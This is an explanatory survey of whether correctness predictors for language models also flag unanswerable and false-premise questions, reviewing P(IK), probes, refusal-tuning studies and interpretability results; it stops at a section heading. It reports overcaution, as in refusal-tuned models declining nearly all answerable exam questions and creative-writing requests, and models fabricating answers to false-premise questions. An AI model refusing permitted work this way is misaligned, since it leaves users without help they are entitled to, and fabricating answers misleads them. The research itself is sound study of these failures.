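# Do correctness predictors trained on answerable questions flag unanswerable and false-premise questions?

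## What correctness predictors estimate, and the ways a question can lack an answer

A language model will give a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not the answer is right. A correctness predictor is a score that estimates, before or after the model answers a question, whether its answer is right. Developers can use this score to decide when the model should answer and when it should abstain, which means declining to answer directly by refusing, admitting ignorance or contesting the question. To build a predictor, researchers need to know which of the model's answers were right, so they usually work with questions that have a reference answer, although people also ask questions that have none.

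The question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" has an obscure answer, Idaho. Nobody can yet answer "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" And "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" assumes something that never happened, so any date would be wrong. A model may fail on all three, but only the rodeo failure would reflect a gap in its own knowledge. A predictor trained on questions like the rodeo one learns to separate the questions that model gets right from those it gets wrong. This training does not determine how the predictor will score the stock question or the Google question.

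### Training P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that the models would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know", and much of the later work builds on it.

They started from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers. For each question they sampled 30 answers from the model at temperature 1, the setting at which the model draws each word with exactly the probability it assigns to that word. Ten worked examples in the prompt kept the answers in a format that a string comparison could grade. The share of correct answers became the label:

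$$y(q) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ to } q \text{ is correct}]$$

If the model got 20 of 30 sampled answers right, the training set held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which is equivalent to a single label of y = 2/3. The researchers added a "value head" to the model, an extra output beside the next-word output that gives a single probability p. They fine-tuned the whole model with this head to minimise the cross-entropy −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). This loss is smallest when p equals y, so a perfectly trained P(IK) is the share of sampled answers that would be correct. A question with many correct answers can therefore score well on lucky guesses. The head computes p at the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer. The researchers had also tried training models to state a percentage in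 words, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

The classifier did well on held-out trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.86 for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a question the model knows above one it does not, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.0. The classifier gave the rodeo question a P(IK) of 18%, and the P(IK) score rises when the prompt includes a source text with the answer.

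A predictor can reach a high AUROC by tracking what this model knows or how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, pretrained on different data. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. The score therefore reflects something specific to each model, but the gap is only about six points, and general difficulty probably accounts for much of what else the score tracks. This matters for questions without answers because many of them do not look difficult. The Google question, for example, is short, plain and about famous names.

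The same team tested how well P(IK) transfers, unchanged, from one kind of question to another. After training on trivia alone, the largest classifier reached an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on story completion, where the model fills in the missing word of a passage. Adding arithmetic, code and story completion to the training data raised the AUROC on school mathematics, which was still excluded from training, to 0.75. The ranking of questions transferred better than the probabilities themselves. On story completion, the trivia-trained classifier gave low probabilities throughout, even to passages the model completed correctly.

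All of these tests used questions with a right answer (a sum, a function that passes its tests, or a missing word), so they are evidence only about transfer between kinds of answerable question. The paper's closest test of a missing answer was a separate multiple-choice experiment, which did not use the P(IK) classifier. The researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration dropped sharply, and even the largest model picked the new option too rarely. This may reflect a bias towards giving some answer, though "none of the above" is itself an answer that can be correct.

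### Other predictors

The name P(IK) also covers a method that needs no training and much less compute. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, asked models "Can you correctly answer the following question? Answer yes or no." and took the probability of "yes", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" sum to one. Prompted and trained P(IK) can behave quite differently. The trained version's meaning is fixed by 30 graded samples per question, while the prompted version's depends on what the model has learned about the phrase "correctly answer".

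After the model proposes an answer, it is shown the question and that answer and must choose between "True" and "False"; P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". Kadavath and colleagues found that the method works better on short-answer tasks when the prompt also shows several other answers sampled from the model. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities for typical answers clustered near 50% and were poorly calibrated, although they still separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree.

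Answer-confidence asks the model nothing. It measures how probable the model found the words of its own answer, usually as the mean log-probability over the answer's T tokens:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The average, unlike the sum, does not penalise an answer for being long. The formula does not measure whether the question made sense. A fluent account of how Zuckerberg founded Google can in principle consist of highly probable words.

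A linear probe works on the model's internal activations. It takes the vector h(q) of activations at some layer, typically at the last token of the question, and computes one weighted sum, w · h(q) + b. Researchers can fit the weights by logistic regression, as Wagner did, or take a shortcut and use the difference of means:

$$w = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{q \in A} h(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B} h(q)$$

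Here A and B are two sets of training questions, and w is the vector from the average activation of B to the average activation of A. A new question scores high if its activations lie far along w. The choice of sets determines what the probe measures. It is a correctness predictor if A contains correctly answered questions and B contains wrongly answered ones, but the same calculation gives an answerability detector if A contains answerable questions and B contains unanswerable ones. Whether the two directions coincide is an empirical question.

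Probes can also predict correctness by detecting how difficult a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states predict correctness before the answer appears. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still distinguished between two answers to the same question.

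The evidence is against these scores being rough copies of one underlying confidence, so a finding about one may not hold for the others. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction a linear accuracy probe reads is nearly at right angles to the direction behind a model's stated confidence. It also reports Kumaran's finding that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. A result about answer-confidence on false premises is therefore weak evidence about trained P(IK).

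### Kinds of unanswerable question

A question is unanswerable if it has no determinate correct answer, no matter who is asked, or if the information supplied does not contain one. Several different defects fit this definition, and researchers have built one or two datasets around each.

Known-unknown questions are those nobody can settle, such as those about the future or unsolved problems. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected such questions from websites like Quora for their dataset SelfAware, and kept only those that three annotators all judged unanswerable. One example is "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" SelfAware also includes other kinds of questions. In a sample of 100, 27% were matters of personal taste and 10% were mathematical problems with too many variables. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues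 (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, had crowdworkers write the questions for KUQ, the source of the stock question. KUQ labels each question with a cause, and its six categories include false assumptions and ambiguity as well as the future and unsolved problems.

A false-premise question takes for granted something untrue. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) defines such a question as one that asks for the missing part of one relation while assuming another relation that doesn't hold. For example, "How many eyes does the sun have?" assumes that the sun has eyes, whereas "Does the sun have eyes?" is an ordinary question with the answer no. The paper's dataset, FalseQA, pairs each false-premise question with a lightly edited sound one, so "List a software that is developed by Edison" becomes a question about Bill Gates. Models that fail on false-premise questions often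 have the relevant knowledge. When asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, all five models tested replied as though tigers laid eggs, yet four of them denied that tigers lay eggs when asked directly.

The false premises in *CREPE* are honest mistakes, unlike those in FalseQA, which are meant to be absurd. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found that about a quarter rest on a false presupposition. A typical example is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", which wrongly assumes that power plants store current. Whether a question makes a given presupposition is open to debate, and the annotators relied on the most upvoted reply to decide.

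Questions about invented entities are similar to false-premise questions. For *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a set called NEC by inserting made-up names into question templates. When asked "What are the main predators of Ruksoup?", one model answered that humans were. They distinguish these questions from false-premise questions, which link familiar things by a relation that does not hold. The unfamiliar name in a NEC question is a cue that the Google question lacks.

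Other questions have an answer, but the model isn't given the information needed to find it. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) asked crowdworkers to write questions that a given paragraph seems to answer but does not. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and the question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" These questions went into SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. MuSiQue has similar questions that require several passages. To say who succeeded the first president of Namibia, a reader must learn who that president was and then who came next. The unanswerable version leaves out one of the passages needed. Someone with an encyclopedia could answer both kinds of question.

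In unanswerable math problems, the missing information is usually a quantity. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, edited school problems to make the dataset UMWP. In one of them, Jack gets "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening, and the problem asks how many more came later in the day than in the morning. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had the model o3-mini edit competition problems in the same way for their dataset SUM. One problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became a problem about subsets of "some positive integers". The flaw in a problem like this can be hard to see without trying to solve it. Two of the paper's authors reviewed a sample and judged 87% of the edits to be correct, so a fair number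 of the "unanswerable" training problems probably have answers.

Finally, ambiguous questions have several reasonable readings with different answers. KUQ's example is "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?", which has an answer for any particular watermelon. The line between ambiguity and missing information is blurry, and datasets draw it differently. UMWP, for example, classifies the question about Jack's emails as ambiguous.

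Questions that people ask in earnest can be unanswerable for any of these reasons. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) analyzes 800 unanswerable questions in six languages. The categories grouped under the single label "unanswerable" include failures to retrieve the right article, queries too ill-defined to interpret, and false premises.

The datasets also differ in where their answerable questions come from and in what they accept as a good reply to an unanswerable one.

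| Dataset | Unanswerable questions | Source of the answerable questions | Good reply to an unanswerable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 1,032 | Three other datasets, matched by similarity | Expresses uncertainty |
| KUQ | 3,437 | Three other datasets, matched by similarity | Expresses uncertainty |
| FalseQA | 2,365 | Light edits of the same questions | Explains why the premise is false |
| CREPE | 2,202 | Same forum | Identifies and corrects the presupposition |
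| NEC | 2,078 | Same templates, real names | Contains words of abstention, apology or denial |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53,775 | Earlier version of the dataset | Abstains |
| UMWP | 2,600 | Four sets of school problems | States that the problem is unanswerable, or gives an expression with a variable |
| SUM | 246 hand-checked test items | Competition problems | "I don't know", word for word |

### The label problem

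The last column makes it hard to grade a correctness predictor on these questions, even though the definition of P(IK) seems to give a simple rule. No direct answer to an unanswerable question is correct, so none of the 30 samples counts as correct, y is 0, and any score well above 0 is an error.

But a model can reply without answering directly. Yu and colleagues argue that a question with a false presupposition can be answered by stating the presupposition and correcting it. They follow Kaplan (1978), who held that the adequate reply to such a question is to deny what it presupposes. Suppose a model answers the power-plant question 30 times, and 12 of the replies explain that plants do not store current. Then y is 0 if only direct answers count, and 0.4 if corrections count as correct. For a model that always corrects the premise, y is 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second, so a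 predictor that outputs 0.9 is badly wrong under the first and nearly right under the second. Some replies are both direct answers and corrections, such as "none" in reply to how many eyes the sun has.

Existing grading rules differ on which responses to an unanswerable question count as correct. Rajpurkar and colleagues give full marks for abstaining and zero for any other response. Shi and colleagues reward only the exact phrase "I don't know", so a reply that identifies the missing quantity but omits the phrase gets no credit. Sun and colleagues are more lenient and treat an answer containing a variable, such as 13 − x for Jack's emails, as a sign that the model detected the missing information.

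The right label for a reply to an unanswerable or false-premise question depends on what the predictor is for. If it forecasts whether a direct answer will be true, the label should be 0. If it decides whether a user should see the model's reply, a good correction should count as a success. The two labels differ on more questions as models improve. Hu and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT satisfactorily handled the tricky questions that defeated most of the models they tried. Tests that use a dataset's division into answerable and unanswerable questions, as Wagner's do, in effect label every unanswerable question 0. They measure whether a score distinguishes defective questions from sound ones, not whether the model handles the defective ones well.

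### A worked AUROC

Wagner sorts questions into three groups: answerable ones the model gets right, answerable ones it gets wrong, and unanswerable ones. An AUROC compares two groups at a time, so the same predictor can do well or badly depending on which two are compared. Suppose a predictor scores five questions as follows.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.9 |
| Answerable, model right | 0.7 |
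| Unanswerable | 0.6 |
| Answerable, model wrong | 0.2 |
| Unanswerable | 0.1 |

The AUROC for answerable against unanswerable questions is the fraction of answerable-unanswerable pairs in which the answerable question scores higher, with ties counting as half. The three answerable and two unanswerable questions form six pairs, and the answerable question scores higher in all of them except 0.2 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If we count only the answerable questions the model got right, they score higher in all four pairs and the AUROC is 1.0. If we count only the one it got wrong, that question scores higher in one of two pairs and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. So this predictor cannot tell a question the model will get wrong from a question with no answer, even though it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

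An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how many unanswerable questions a system would answer. The approval rate is the share it would answer, and calculating it requires a threshold. If the model answers whenever the score exceeds 0.5, it answers one of the two unanswerable questions here, an approval rate of 50%. Halving all five scores while keeping that threshold leaves every AUROC the same but lowers the approval rate to zero. The model also no longer answers the two questions it would have got right.

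## The case for one shared signal

P(IK) forecasts whether a direct answer will be correct, so it should be zero for an unanswerable question and zero or nearly zero for an obscure trivia question that the model always gets wrong. A good predictor would therefore give both questions a low score, and developers would need no separate detector for questions without answers.

This only works if the predictor stays accurate on kinds of questions missing from its training data, and training on trivia does not guarantee that. So the argument also depends on a claim about what the predictor learns to detect.

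The most obvious candidate for a shared signal is recall. Suppose a model tends to answer a trivia question correctly when its activations favour one specific answer, and wrongly when they favour none. The model has nothing to recall for "What are the main predators of Ruksoup?" or for the question about the best stock of the next decade. A predictor that detects missing recall would give both questions a low score, even with no such questions in its training data. A low score on the Zuckerberg question would be harder to explain this way, because the founding date of Google is common knowledge and the model may recall it readily.

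If the account is right, a correctness predictor should give an unanswerable question about the same score as an answerable question that the model gets wrong. The scores would then separate unanswerable questions from correctly answered ones with a high AUROC, but from wrongly answered ones with an AUROC near 0.5.

### Confidence trained on graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained language models to judge their own answers and then tested them on unanswerable questions. They used six LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, all now several generations old. The training data were about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 public datasets. Each model read a question and its own proposed answer, and learned to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the proposed answer was correct.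 The score is the probability of "yes". Like P(True), it depends on the answer as well as the question, but here the model is trained to produce it.

The researchers then ran the tuned models on both halves of SelfAware. The scores were calibrated on the answerable questions. They were lower on the unanswerable questions than the scores from an untuned model prompted to classify its own answer as true or false.

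This result fits the shared-signal view, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Kapoor and colleagues show the size of the drop only in a plot, and they found prompted scores poorly calibrated in general. If the untuned scores were too high on all questions, tuning could have lowered them all equally, which would also produce a drop on unanswerable questions. Supporting the view requires a gap between the tuned model's scores on answerable and unanswerable questions, and the paper reports no AUROC for that comparison. Even a clear gap could partly reflect phrasing, because SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in wording.

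None of the 16 training datasets is a collection of unanswerable questions. A few, such as Adversarial NLI, include items where the correct answer is that a text neither supports nor contradicts a claim. Because these items have a correct answer, they would not have trained the model to give low scores to unanswerable questions.

Two further experiments in the paper support different conclusions. One shows that a trained score can carry over to a very different task. Although the training data contained no code, the tuned Mistral 7B reached an AUROC of 0.85 on 62 easy programming problems, compared with 0.66 for the untuned prompt.

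In the other experiment, the researchers kept the correctness labels but replaced the models' answers with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting score predicted correctness about as well as a small classifier on frozen activations, but clearly worse than the full method. Much of the score therefore seems to depend on which kinds of question the models tend to get wrong. A predictor that works this way has learned error rates for science and reading-comprehension questions but has had no chance to learn one for questions about the future.

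### Refusals learned from wrong answers

The most striking numbers supporting a shared signal come from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which trained models to indicate when they don't know an answer. The model first answers every training question once. The researchers then add "I am sure" after the reference answer if the model's answer matched it, or "I am unsure" if it didn't, and fine-tune the model on the result. In a variant called R-Tuning-R, they replace the reference answer to each missed question with an expression of ignorance.

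They tested both versions on the unanswerable questions of FalseQA, NEC and SelfAware, using models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the range of refusal rates across the three models. For plain R-Tuning, a refusal is presumably an answer followed by "I am unsure".

| Training | FalseQA | NEC | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 87–97% | 96–99% | 91–97% |
| R-Tuning-R | 98–99% | over 99% | 99–100% |
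| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2–18% | 1–21% | 5–35% |
| None | 9–24% | 2–7% | 17–28% |

The prompt allowed the models in the last two rows to refuse, but they still answered most of the questions. At first glance, models that learned to flag their own mistakes also learned to flag questions with no answer.

Zhang and colleagues do not state which training set produced these figures. One of their mixtures includes FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which "not enough info" is one of three choices. R-Tuning-R has a more specific problem because its 16 expressions of ignorance come from Yin and colleagues, who built SelfAware. They include "It is impossible to know" and "It is difficult to predict", which suit a question about the future better than a missed trivia question, so training taught the model phrases that fit unanswerable questions.

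A bigger problem is that the table has no refusal rate for comparable answerable questions, so a model that refused every question would get 100% in every column.

Other results in the same paper suggest this worry is justified. After R-Tuning-R, the smallest model refused 97.6% of the MMLU questions in subjects outside its training data. These are multiple-choice exam questions that all have answers, so the model's refusal rates of 98% or more on unanswerable questions are almost no evidence that it distinguishes the two kinds of question. The training labels probably explain this. Before fine-tuning, the model got about 21% of MMLU questions right, which is worse than guessing among four options, so roughly four in five of its training examples would have included an expression of ignorance.

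The 13-billion-parameter model was more selective. It answered 48% of MMLU questions in new subjects and 30% of questions in new domains of ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, but fewer than 1% of the unanswerable questions. Something about the unanswerable questions did lead this model to treat them differently, although exam questions and one-line facts are a poor match for them. The model's caution also reduced its correct answers on the ParaRel questions to about 23% of the total (30% answered, 76% of those correctly), compared with 34% for the original model.

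### Over-refusal

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied this side effect in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They report that replacing the answers to missed questions with "I don't know" in training, much as R-Tuning-R does, cut the model's accuracy by more than a third on two datasets. Accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

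They trace the losses to two causes. One is that fine-tuning changes what a model can answer, while the labels describe the model before training. When they lightly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already knew well, its accuracy improved on 69% of the questions it had mostly got wrong. Those questions would still be labeled "I don't know".

The other cause, which matters more here, is that a question labelled "I don't know" can produce nearly the same activations in the model as a question that kept its answer. Zhu and colleagues matched each "I don't know" question to the most similar question that had kept its answer, measuring similarity by the cosine between the model's activations. Even at a strict threshold of 0.97, a substantial share of the "I don't know" questions had a match. The model cannot easily refuse one question and answer the other when their activations are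 so similar, so it learns a broad tendency to refuse. That tendency would extend to unanswerable questions even if the model had no signal that they lack an answer.

### Refusing more or distinguishing better

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, August 2026) provides the comparison missing from the R-Tuning table. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B in several ways and measured refusals on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They used FalseQA, NEC and RefuNQ, the last of which replaces nouns in ordinary questions with invented ones.

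Their main method, Recall Rewrite, starts from 3,468 prompts with human-written replies. A stronger model splits each reply into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if the base model gives a supporting answer to at least two questions and a contradicting answer to at most two. The stronger model then removes the unknown claims from the reply, or replaces the reply with a refusal if too little remains, which it did for 302 prompts. In one prompt, the user asked which song some lyrics came from. The right answer is "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model named a U2 song all ten times, so the new reply was a refusal. The refusals therefore mostly mark answerable questions where the base model lacks the knowledge.

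Becker and colleagues report recall R, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision P, the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. With equal numbers of both kinds, these two figures fix the share F of answerable questions that it refuses:

$$F = R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

For standard fine-tuning on FalseQA, R is 0.566 and P is 0.831, so F is about 0.12.

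A model can raise R just by refusing more of everything. A rough way to allow for this is to assume that its inclination to refuse follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of question, and that it refuses above some cut-off. The two refusal rates then imply an AUROC that does not depend on the cut-off, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z its inverse:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z(R)-z(F)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

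| Questions | Training | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Standard | 57% | 12% | 0.83 |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% | 0.78 |
| NEC | Standard | 44% | 12% | 0.77 |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% | 0.77 |
| RefuNQ | Standard | 51% | 24% | 0.69 |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% | 0.73 |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse far more unanswerable questions, but it also roughly doubled the refusals of answerable ones. By this estimate, the model became worse at distinguishing false-premise questions from sound ones, no better with the invented names in NEC, and slightly better on RefuNQ. The estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption, and the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the training seems mainly to have lowered the model's threshold for refusing. The same effect probably explains much of the near-total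 refusal rates in R-Tuning. The Recall Rewrite model even refused prompts that have little to do with knowledge. On a test of instruction-following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

A control experiment in the paper is better evidence for a shared signal. The researchers kept the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in every run, and varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers were known to the base model. With 100% known claims, the model had the best balance of precision and recall on all three question sets. With 50% or 0%, recall on NEC and RefuNQ fell to the level of the other training methods, and precision was lower than theirs. The number of refusals cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in every run. Apart from somewhat shorter answers in the 0% run, which the researchers could not avoid, the runs differed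 only in how well the training answers matched what the model knew. This changed how the model handled questions about things that do not exist, as the recall account predicts.

The link looks much weaker for false premises. After standard fine-tuning, the model almost never refused for lack of knowledge. It declined 4 of 500 requests for a short biography, although a fact-check supported only 36% of the claims in the biographies it wrote. Yet it already refused 57% of the false-premise questions in FalseQA. Recall Rewrite raised refusals from 4 to 252 on the biographies, but only from 57% to 64% on FalseQA. Refusals of invented names rose much more, from 44% to 66% on NEC. Biographies and short questions are different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that this model's refusals of false premises are largely separate from its ability to detect gaps in its knowledge.

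### Scores that follow the answer's availability

Refusals are an indirect measure because they mix the underlying signal with the model's willingness to decline. The trained P(IK) classifier gives more direct evidence of what a score detects. Kadavath and colleagues trained it only on bare questions, yet its score for the rodeo question rose from 18% to 78% when the question followed an article containing the answer. The classifier also gave higher scores to school mathematics problems that came with helpful hints, and its scores changed sensibly when the hints were misleading.

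The question is identical with and without the article, so neither its phrasing nor its obscurity can explain the rise in the score. The score must depend partly on whether the answer is available. This supports the recall account and gives some reason to expect that correctness predictors will flag questions whose only defect is missing information.

The rodeo test does not cover the harder version of that case, though. A classifier that responds to any relevant-looking text would also give high scores to the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, whose paragraphs look relevant but lack the answer. The results with misleading hints are some evidence that the classifier is not that simple, but those hints were for math problems that have answers. An article about Google would give the company's founding date but would not make the Zuckerberg question answerable.

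### The direction behind "I don't know"

If correctness predictors and abstention share a signal, a probe trained only to predict correctness should also pick out the questions on which a model abstains. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *No Answer Needed*. For six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed a difference-of-means direction for correctness from activations recorded before the model answered trivia questions.

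The direction transferred well to some other factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on held-out trivia, 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in, and 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people. On school mathematics it was 0.50 to 0.60, close to chance. As with trained P(IK), the ranking transferred better than the scores. For Ministral 8B, the AUROC on the city questions was 0.84, but a classifier using a threshold set on the trivia data was only 50% accurate.

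Some of the models replied "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt asked for a specific answer. Those questions lay further towards the "incorrect" end of the direction than questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also measures confidence, and that a model replies "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low.

Part of this result follows from the way they built the direction, because they counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer. Let r be the share of such replies among the incorrect answers, and let μ stand for the average activation of each group. The direction is then

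$$w = (\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}) + r\,(\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{don't know}})$$

The second term points away from the "I don't know" replies by construction. If r is small, the term has little effect and the finding holds. Refitting the direction without those replies would show whether the finding depends on this term.

Some independent evidence supports a link between knowledge and abstention. The paper cites Ferrando and colleagues, who found internal directions that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Pushing a chat model's activations along these directions made it either refuse to answer or make something up.

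Every question in the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues has an answer, so the "I don't know" replies reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, Mistral 7B gave this reply when asked for the birth year of "Victoria (Royal Family from Germany)". Its highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its high-scoring mistakes put A. A. Milne's birth ten years late. These examples are consistent with a direction that largely tracks how famous the person is. Such a direction would give a low score to a question about Ruksoup, but probably a high one to a question about Zuckerberg and Google.

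## The case for two separate signals

A predictor that tracks fame would give the Zuckerberg question a high score, and training on trivia would not correct this error because the training data contain no questions of that kind. Those who argue for two signals conclude that a correctness predictor learns only about correctness, and that a model's grasp of whether a question has an answer is separate and needs its own detector.

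### What the training data leave open

Training selects the predictor whose scores best match the labels on the training questions. Two predictors could agree on every answerable question while one gives 0.05 to every unanswerable question and the other gives 0.95. If all the training questions have answers, both predictors have the same loss, so training provides no basis for choosing between them. Testing on more held-out trivia would not distinguish them either. The first predictor fits the definition of P(IK) better, but the definition affects training only if some labels reflect it.

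A real predictor will still give unanswerable questions some score. That score depends on which properties of a question the predictor came to use. For a difference-of-means probe, a simplified case shows how. Suppose the activations on a question q are

$$h(q) = f(q)\,u + a(q)\,v + r(q)$$

Here f is how familiar the subject is, a is 1 if the question has an answer and 0 if it does not, u and v are the directions that carry these two properties, and r is everything else, which on average is the same for right and wrong answers. Every training question has a = 1, so v appears in both class averages and cancels in the subtraction:

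$$w = (\bar f_{\text{right}} - \bar f_{\text{wrong}})\,u$$

If u and v are at right angles, an unanswerable question gets the same score as an equally familiar answerable one. At any other angle, its score is higher or lower, and the training labels did not determine which.

If correctness predictors detect missing recall, they will still give many unanswerable questions low scores. Those scores would depend on how the model represents questions, so researchers have to measure them and cannot infer them from the training objective.

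### A predictor that has learned only familiarity

Consider an invented predictor whose score depends on familiarity alone, with f running from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \text{sigmoid}(4f - 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4f-2)}}$$

| Question (invented values) | Familiarity f | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False premise about a famous person | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Obscure but answerable | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| About an invented person | 0.05 | 0.14 |

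With a threshold of 0.5, the model answers the false-premise question and declines the other two. Testing this predictor only on invented names would give an approval rate near zero, and someone might conclude that it detects questions without answers. Testing it on false premises about celebrities would give one near 100%. Because the obscure question scores below the false-premise one, the AUROC for sound questions against false premises could fall below 0.5.

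### Familiarity inside the models

Models carry a signal much like f. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for it with sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active mostly on known entities, or mostly on unknown ones, across all four types.

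In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best known-entity feature is active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the best unknown-entity feature is active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Both are active at the last word of the name, where the model's activations depend only on the text up to that word. In "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", a feature like this can therefore indicate at "Zuckerberg" that the name is familiar, but not that the question falsely joins it to "Google", which comes later.

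The features also affect behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature to its activations raised refusals to nearly 100%, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, including the parts that retrieve facts about it. Unfamiliarity and failed recall are therefore causally connected, which helps explain why one signal might cover both obscure questions and invented names.

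Another result in the paper fits less well with the idea of two separate signals. The researchers looked in an older Gemma chat model for features whose activity, just before the answer, differed most between right and wrong answers. The best one predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73. It was chosen using only answerable questions, yet in ordinary text it is most active on passages about things that are undisclosed or undetermined, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Known-unknown questions might activate it too, although a question about transport in 2050 doesn't explicitly state that something is unknown, as a report on an unexplained fire does.

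### The default of declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They traced which internal features pushed the model towards the first word of its reply. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. This reply was driven by a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant.

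Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the default, and features for known entities suppress it. When the prompt named Michael Jordan instead of Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

Recognising a name can lead a model to answer even when it lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about a less prominent researcher, it said it could not name a paper. In Karpathy's case, some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer.

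The Karpathy question has correct answers, so this was an ordinary error. A false-premise question about famous people could go wrong in the same way. The "can't answer" features are active both in statements that information is missing and in objections to a question's premise. The two very familiar names in the Google question would tend to suppress these features, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test this. Their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activations. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Michael Jordan prompt, for example, was not enough to cause a refusal.

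The mechanism also makes it less clear whether one signal is enough or two are needed. Different parts of the model may detect unfamiliar names and false premises but activate the same "can't answer" features. A detector that read those features could catch both kinds of question, but only when the features had already begun to activate.

### Correctness and answerability on the same questions

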